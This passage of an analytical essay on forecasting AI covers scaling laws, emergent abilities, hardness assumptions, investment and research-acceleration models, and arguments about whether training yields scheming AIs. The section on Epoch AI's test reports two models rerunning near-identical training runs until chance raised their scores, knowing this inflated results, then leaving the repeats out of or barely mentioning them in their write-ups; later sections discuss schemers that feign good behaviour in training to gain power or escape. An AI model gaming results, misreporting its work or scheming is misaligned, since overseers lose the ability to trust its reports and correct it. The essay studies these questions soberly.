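Both c and u are measurable properties of the text, so the calculation has no adjustable parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models on a set of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the measured exponents agreed well with the calculated ones. The calculation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever correlations it can detect. They expect this assumption to be false for simpler kinds of network.

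Liu and Gore defend a rival theory, in which the details of the data hardly affect the exponents. The last step in a language model, softmax, turns scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, softmax makes the training signal fade in a way that produces an exponent of 1/3, whatever the text is about. A model also stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and the resulting interference is inversely proportional to the model's width. Its layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth. Together, the width and depth effects give an exponent of 1/3 for size. The exponent for compute is 1/6 when developers divide it well between size and data. Halving the loss above the minimum would then take 64 (2⁶) times as much compute.

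The corrected constants, 0.35 and 0.37, are close to 1/3, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism. For the claim about width, the theory requires an exponent of 1, and measurements on real models gave 0.91 ± 0.04. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a matching exponent would not identify the cause, and suggests altering the width or the features and checking whether loss changes as the theory requires. There are also other possible explanations. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) find power laws when networks learn random walks, which are sequences of steps from point to point on a graph, even where the data contain no obvious power law. They add that an older theory, based on the smooth geometric shape of data such as images, does not seem to apply to separate tokens.

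The choice between theories matters most beyond the range of the measurements. Suppose developers use up the supply of fresh text. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that training on old text again reveals no new long-range correlations, so progress from data should stall. Liu and Gore argue that training is limited by the number of steps, and that reusing text may keep lowering the loss. The two theories may describe different conditions, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models that weren't limited by size or compute. But a forecaster with only the fitted formula has no way to notice this question, because D counts tokens without distinguishing new ones from old.

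Li and Maddison provide some direct evidence that a mechanism helps with prediction. They replaced the usual formula with a simplified picture of training, in which a model takes noisy steps downhill on a bowl-shaped surface. Their version predicted held-out losses better than the formula did, across gaps in compute of up to 1,000 times. Its additional adjustable constants gave it no automatic advantage on runs that weren't used to fit it. Their largest model had only 2 billion parameters, so the result supports the approach more than it supports any forecast about 2030.

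### From loss to abilities

Loss behaves somewhat like bismuth, and benchmark scores somewhat like wax. Loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so a sudden improvement on any one kind of text barely changes it. "Benchmark score", like "wax", is a generic name for different mixtures, and a regularity found in one need not hold in another. But loss isn't quite like an element, since its constants change with the text and the architecture, and some benchmarks do turn out to be predictable.

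*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

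In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the answer counts only when all ten tokens are right, the expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct arithmetic answers, the sudden jump became a smooth rise. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and one giving credit only if the model's top choice was correct.

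This explains many jumps well, but it doesn't make them harmless or easy to foresee. A shopkeeper needs the whole sum to be right, and to predict when it will be right, a forecaster has to know how the score depends on the smooth quantity. For addition, p¹⁰ is a reasonable guess. For running a business, nobody knows how many steps have to go right, and multiplying the probabilities would give the wrong answer because a manager can notice and fix mistakes.

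Researchers have since tested how well results from small models predict large models' performance on particular tasks. Samir Gadre and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained 104 models and predicted larger models' average error over a group of tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. Average error is easier to predict than error on a single task, because jumps on different tasks come at different points and partly cancel out. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues, also in 2024, predicted scores on single tasks in two steps. They used a model's size and amount of training data to predict its loss on the task's correct answers, then used that loss to predict its score. Their small models used about 1% of the large models' compute. On four multiple-choice tests, their predictions for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters were within two percentage points of the actual scores.

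Those tests were a favourable selection. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' data and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of them. On others, scores jumped, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also change the pattern.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can be hard to predict even when the probability a model gives to the right option is predictable. That probability may rise steadily, but the model still fails if it gives a wrong option a higher one. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that forecasters therefore also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the right answer doesn't determine. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute.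 But extrapolation would have misled forecasters on hindsight neglect, a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A forecast of a particular score is fairly well warranted when the task already shows steady improvement, researchers have measured how its score relates to a loss, and the next model is similar to earlier ones. But predictions about advanced AI usually concern abilities that no existing model has. If every model so far scores zero at founding a new branch of science, those scores are as consistent with a jump next year as with one in thirty years. Giving partial credit might reveal progress, as it did for addition, but someone would first have to work out what deserves it.

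### Hardness assumptions and "AI cannot do this"

Computer scientists can prove that some tasks are impossible for any program. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Forecasters can therefore predict, without relying on a trend, that no future AI will do this. But few practical tasks have been proved impossible. More often, a claim that AI can't solve some problem quickly depends on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that every algorithm for the problem takes at least a certain time.

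Two standard examples were about the following problems:

- *3SUM*: given n numbers, do any three of them add up to zero? The textbook method takes about n² steps.
- *All-pairs shortest paths*: given a network of n points with a length for each link, how long is the shortest route between every pair? The textbook method takes about n³ steps.

For decades researchers could improve on these methods only slightly, never enough to lower the exponent, and they came to assume that nobody could lower it for either problem. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995 steps when the inputs are whole numbers of reasonable size. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm.

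In practice this changes almost nothing yet. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n². The new 3SUM algorithm would halve the number of steps only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, where n^0.0008 reaches 2. For shortest paths, the same saving would require a network of about 10⁶⁰² points. The true sizes are larger still, because these figures leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. A forecaster who said that no AI will soon solve huge 3SUM problems in a tenth of the usual time can keep the prediction, but needs a different reason for it. The old assumption is false, so it can no longer be used to rule out even a much faster algorithm, such as one that takes n^1.5 steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect the exponents to fall further.

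Norton distrusts the kind of evidence that supported the assumptions. Many clever people had tried and failed, and others concluded that everyone would fail. That inference needs a fact about the problem, or at least about how thoroughly people had searched. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to adapt known methods of matrix multiplication without success. Claude's algorithm uses a less familiar method from 1982, based on an identity whose pattern of terms lets the algorithm skip most of the computation when only a few entries of the product are needed. Their failures with other identities didn't show whether this one would work.

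Researchers had also taken comfort from *reductions*, proofs that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield a fast algorithm for another. When dozens of linked problems have resisted for decades, each assumption can seem to be supported by dozens of separate failures, but the same links allow one success to undermine many assumptions at once. Both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to a problem about finding triangles in networks, so one fast algorithm for a lopsided version of that problem was enough to speed up both, along with many others. Where a reduction shows only that solving a problem quickly would speed up one of these, the problem hasn't become any easier, but an argument that it must be hard has gone. One such argument concerned attention, the calculation by which language models relate tokens to one another. It supported a limit on how fast a computer could update the result as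 the input changes, and the limit has now lost that support.

Since then, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) has given a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to finding any larger odd number of values that add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve on the standard methods for more than three values, and had offered a reason why those problems were harder. That reason may still apply to even numbers of values.

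Some hardness assumptions have better support. The strong exponential time hypothesis states, roughly, that to decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, no algorithm does much better in general than trying all 2ⁿ settings. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that for 3SUM, people already knew how to check in about n^1.5 steps a suitable proof that no solution exists, which is well below the time needed to search for a solution. They add that nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the true-or-false problem unless the checker may use randomness. This fact about the problem itself gives some reason to expect that the new methods won't carry over, though it doesn't prove that no other method will work.

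Even a true hardness assumption may be irrelevant to a prediction about AI. These assumptions are about finding exact answers for the worst possible inputs as the inputs grow without limit. A delivery company wants a short route through a few hundred real addresses, and can accept one that is 1% longer than the best. Someone arguing that AI will never plan deliveries well would have to show that near-perfect routes through ordinary towns are hard to find, but existing software already finds them.

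## Using economic facts to project investment and the pace of research

Scaling laws relate compute to a model's loss, but a forecaster still has to estimate how much compute developers will buy and how quickly researchers will learn to use it better. These are separate predictions, since AI could speed up its own development in a year when investment falls, or might never do so despite years of continued investment in data centres.

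### How long spending can keep growing

The computing capacity that companies add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

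AI revenue seems to be accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year in 2026. But he also finds that OpenAI has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so the total can accelerate even if neither company does. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5 times a year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, then 4.9, 6.4 and 8.0 times. The rate rises only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the series past 10.

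Companies invest when they expect a good enough return and can raise the money. For the next year or two, a forecaster can check this directly from chip orders and buildings under construction. After that, the forecast depends on what investors believe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than current revenue. So investors' optimism can warrant a forecast of high spending even if the optimism is mistaken. But unlike the melting point of bismuth, that optimism can vanish within weeks.

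The evidence on actual returns is thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

In a discussion on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that a loss of investor confidence would slow progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company could buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and hire their researchers. A reader objects that nobody would build new chip factories, so the compute added each year would stay about constant. These answers are compatible, since existing data centres would survive a crash but total capacity would then grow roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

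Even confident investors have limited money. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, then 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity requires spending to grow 2.5 / 1.4, or about 1.8 times a year. At that rate, spending that started at 1% of a country's output would equal all of it in about eight years. Investors would stop well before that, and power shortages or local opposition could stop them sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The present facts therefore support a forecast of much more compute in 2027 and 2028, but not of growth at today's rate through the 2030s.

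### A model of research that speeds itself up

Economists who study innovation have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S halves the compute needed for a given performance, and let R be the amount of research effort. In suitable units, the growth rate of S is

(1/S) × dS/dt = R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas.

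If AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). The growth rate then increases over time only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

This example assumes β = 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer. Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take 26 months at r = 1.2, 45 months at r = 1 and 91 months at r = 0.8.

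The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling 24% shorter than the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. The economic model *GATE* (2025) has default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32. Its r of 1.25 is also above 1, but each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last. By the same formula, progress would take more than six years to become ten times as fast, and software would have to be about three trillion times as efficient as it is now. Progress would probably run into some limit before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 in any case, because otherwise the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time, as the faster-than-exponential curve for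 time horizons did.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software: it lets developers run more AI research on the same chips, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The first effect isn't enough on its own, because if people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can become at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are.

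For the period before full automation, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Models have since gained 16 points, and Anthropic's staff now estimate that AI makes them four times as productive. That is about 9% a point, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the staff's fourfold estimate is too high.

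Better measurements are starting to appear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if all AI research sped up this much, the gain would reach 15% per point only if the two models were about four points apart or less. The pilot also tested only one optimisation task, which is a narrow sample of research.

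### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r roughly by dividing one growth rate by another. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just made up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when

r = (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of R)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training large models to ten times for the whole development process. If effort still triples, these give r = 0.83 and r = 2.1. At r = 2.1, their threshold falls from 15% a point to about 7%, which the 9% gain would already exceed. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

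According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to estimate such returns, dividing growth rates probably overestimates r substantially for computer chess. The survey's own estimate for chess, the field with the best data, is 0.825, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

For AI itself, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted the authors who published in each of three subfields and compared the counts with historical progress. Their central estimates, according to Chan and colleagues, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a much lower figure, which comes from data on the whole economy.

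| Source | Field | r |
|---|---|---|
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | Whole economy | 0.32 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.825 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI training | 1 |
| *GATE* | Several kinds of software | 1.25 |
| Ho and Whitfill, as reported by Chan and colleagues | Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Averaging the estimates in the table would be a mistake. The whole economy includes industries such as hairdressing and house-building, and *Estimating Idea Production* finds remarkably weak evidence that the number of researchers drives the economy's productivity. The estimates for AI are more relevant, but they describe human researchers whose compute was growing fast, while the prediction is about AI researchers whose compute hardly grows.

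Chan and colleagues explain that some improvements help only in large training runs, so estimates of r may credit software with gains that needed more compute. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so they would understate r. Counting authors can bias estimates in either direction.

The formula may also fail when the research workforce becomes enormous, because economists have tested it only against growth of a few percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same formula but also considers one in which the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then only double the rate of progress, whereas the usual formula with λ = 1 multiplies it by a thousand, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. To choose between the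 two formulas, a forecaster would need to know how much AI research can be done in parallel.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the effect

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. If they can't make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, a larger AI workforce will be left waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how readily companies replace researchers with compute when the relative price of compute falls. Either input can largely replace the other if σ is above 1, but the scarcer one limits progress if σ is below 1.

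Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ = 2.58, so a software-driven acceleration is possible if r is high enough. But the largest models also grew. If experiments are useful only when they are nearly as large as the latest model, they became more expensive relative to wages. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Progress would then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as researchers used them up. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

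The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether we count arithmetic operations or near-frontier experiments. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, but developers who followed the 2020 scaling laws built models that were too large for their training data.

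Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, nine times as much as went to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

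AI companies could investigate the question directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that using AI labour would make these experiments cheaper. Outsiders can learn little in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

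### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions whether there are good grounds to expect the acceleration to last. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model, which he takes from Nick Bostrom's work, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth doesn't show that the growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model of accelerating population growth, for example, implied an infinite population by 2026.

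Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put in enough extra research effort to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

The model already includes this difficulty as β, so showing that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to show that r is below 1. Thorstad's own example of chips suggests that r is above 1. A doubling every two years is a growth rate of 0.35 a year, and an eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years is a rate of 0.067. Dividing the first by the second gives r of about 5. This shortcut tends to overestimate r, and the effort here includes equipment as well as people, but the estimate would have to be about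 five times too high for the true value to be below 1. An r above 1 means that chip progress would have accelerated if better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers.

Thorstad's point about *sustained* growth is harder to answer, because r has to stay above 1 while software improves enormously, and a historical average doesn't guarantee that it will. The two sides often defend different conclusions here. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on software inconclusive and argues only that accelerating growth is plausible enough to prepare for. Chan and colleagues' calculation needs r to hold for about nine doublings, a 500-fold gain in efficiency. This is a weaker assumption than the unlimited growth in Bostrom's model.

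On the material theory, calling a claim "extraordinary" also needs support from facts. Thorstad means that the claim has a low prior probability, but the population example gives little reason to assign it one, since population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children. Still, Thorstad can show that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't established it without showing that it is improbable, and the estimates of r don't establish it either.

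### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

Whatever r is, the feedback can't become the main driver of progress until AI does the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

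Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye credit it with 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

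The test shows that these two models could not do this project unaided, and that a person would have had to check their work. It is weaker evidence about AI research in general. Epoch chose SDPO because it had succeeded, and many human teams given 3,000 processor hours would also fail to invent something as good. The 15% is not the share of AI research that AI can do, and it doesn't give a value for r.

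A follow-up avoids the problem of choosing a method that had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only had to carry out a method that was known to work. Astra scored highest of all the models, but neither matched the paper's result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

AI agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none found a fundamentally new method. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns against inferring from such tasks that AI can do research as a whole.

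If AI improves only the parts of research that are easy to score, progress may speed up briefly and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they cut that stage's compute to zero, training still uses half as much compute as before.

### The biological anchors forecast

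One well-known forecast went wrong because of its estimate of research progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain and its evolution as "biological anchors" to estimate how much compute training such a system would take. Combining this requirement with trends in falling compute prices, rising budgets and better algorithms, Cotra arrived at a median date of around 2050.

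Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold gain each year, which means that it halves in under eight months. Over five years, the compute needed falls by a factor of three to six under Cotra's assumption and by a factor of 243 under the newer estimate. The error is therefore a factor of roughly 40 to 80 after five years, and it keeps growing.

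Such an error can shift the predicted date by many years. Suppose advanced AI needs a billion times more effective compute than developers have now, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets double the supply each year. The wait is about 22 years if better algorithms multiply effective compute by a further 1.3 each year, and about 12 years if they multiply it by 3.

When Cotra made the forecast, the only study of algorithmic progress was by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed for one image-recognition result had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that rounding it up would still have given a date that was far too late. Even a 16-month halving time gives a gain of only about 13 times in five years. A reader suspects that social pressure kept the forecast respectable, and that Cotra would otherwise have adjusted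 another input. Whatever the motive, nobody had the fact the forecast needed to connect progress in recognising images to progress in training much more general systems.

Cotra warned in the report that algorithmic progress was a weak input, because Cotra had spent less time on it than on the model's other main components. By 2022, Cotra had moved the median forecast to around 2040.

A later forecast based on the brain relies even more on algorithms. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that developers can already match the brain's computing speed, the compute of a human lifetime and, for most tasks, the data a person learns from, but still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that the total compute needed to find one is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between what developers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵,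 an upper limit for evolution. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen ranges, a 20% chance, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. Erdil calls the even spread conservative and chose it because there is no easy way to narrow the range. No fact about how people discover algorithms supports it, so the 20% has even less support than Cotra's halving time, which started from a measurement.

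## Using facts about training to predict what an AI will aim at

A forecaster who knows what an AI will be able to do may still not know what it will try to do, because developers don't write an aim directly into a model. They train it by gradient descent, in which software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the model's score on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve the score. After many repetitions the model behaves in ways that score well, but several different aims could produce the same behaviour. In 2023 Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, but both aims earned the same score until the coin moved.

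### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* whether advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, and calls a model that does this a *schemer*. One argument for expecting schemers compares the number of aims that would lead to each kind of model. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode.

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific aim to score well. It has to value gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
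2. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because power would help with any of these and good behaviour in training is a way to get power.
3. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The last step follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each candidate, and Carlsmith doubts that it is. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith also imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming aims for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the candidates, a hundred steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. But a step can favour non-schemers only if they score better. Carlsmith thinks they might,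 because a schemer has to use some of its reasoning for its long-term plans instead of the task.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. Many different aims would lead to scheming, and nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them all, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. After considering other arguments too, Carlsmith estimates the probability of scheming at about 25%. The estimate assumes a model that is somewhat better than people, has coherent goals, understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks.

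### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Their example is a network trained on 992 additions of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million such additions and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 complete tables of answers agree with the training examples. Almost all of these tables are wrong about almost every other addition. Someone who counted tables would expect the network to memorise its 992 answers and fail on the rest, but real networks learn to do additions they weren't trained on.

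Networks that fail this way exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding a network for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary gradient descent passed close to many such networks and ended at one that was right 98.5% of the time on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody defeats the strict version of the counting argument, but that only removes a reason to expect scheming. A figure as low as 0.1% needs its own warrant. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest some, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes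 a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape.

Some readers of the essay reply that the parody counts the wrong things. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and far more parameter settings produce a simple function, such as addition, than produce any one irregular table. Counting settings instead of tables can therefore favour networks that add correctly. But a counting argument for scheming would need to compare the number of parameter settings that produce schemers with the number that don't, and nobody has done this.

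The readers also disagree about what to learn from the coin game. One points out that moving the coin in only a few percent of training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless strange aims would still have fitted the examples. Another answers that a capable schemer would collect the coin during training whatever its real aim was, so no variation in the examples would expose it. The coin game therefore supports predictions about advanced AI much less than it supports predictions about programs too simple to scheme.

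*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) recommends studying the process that selects aims instead of the space of possible aims. In the comments, its author gives the example of legs. Perhaps hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legged animals without much trouble. A commenter objects that friendly aims would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of aims. The author replies that this is just another counting argument, which counts spaces of aims instead of aims.

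On the material theory, the missing fact is how often gradient descent produces each kind of aim when several would score equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term *inductive bias* only for a preference that breaks such ties.

### What gradient descent tends to find

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured a preference for simple functions in small networks. Each network took seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and learned the right answer for 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit those answers and differ on the other 64 combinations. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on new combinations. The trained networks did much better, provided the true function was simple.

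To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Let K be a function's complexity, roughly the length in bits of its compressed description. Then

number of functions with complexity K ≈ 2ᴷ

probability of each one ≈ 2⁻ᴷ

The two cancel out, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though there are far more complex functions. Suppose the right answers come from a function with K = 30. A random network has a chance of about 2⁻³⁰ of computing that function, and about 2⁻⁶⁴ of matching all 64 answers by luck with an unrelated one. Among the networks that fit, the true function is therefore about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, times as likely as a lucky match. If all functions were equally likely, the true function would be one of 2 × 10¹⁹ equally likely candidates.

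Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the random parameters from a wider range. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the number of complex functions, and the networks became much worse at learning simple targets. The same could be true of aims, so someone who showed that gradient descent strongly disfavours each individual scheming aim would still need to know how many such aims there are.

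The probabilities above are for random parameters, and training could favour some functions more than random sampling does. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard 2020) found that gradient descent reached functions about as often as random sampling would among networks that fit the data, and that the training settings had a smaller effect. If this holds generally, the share of parameter settings that produce a behaviour is a good guide to how likely training is to produce it.

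In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a way to estimate this share for larger networks. For a trained language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated the chance of getting its behaviour at random as one in a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. The one they deliberately trained to generalise badly occupied a smaller share than the ordinary one, as expected if gradient descent favours behaviours with larger shares. But they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values, and they say the idea needs more research.

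These results support a fairly confident prediction that a small network will find a simple function that fits its data, if one exists. The support is weaker for large language models, where Ebtekar and colleagues see only "some indications" of a similar bias toward simple functions. There is hardly any support for predictions about an AI's aims, because nobody has estimated what share of parameter settings would produce a schemer.

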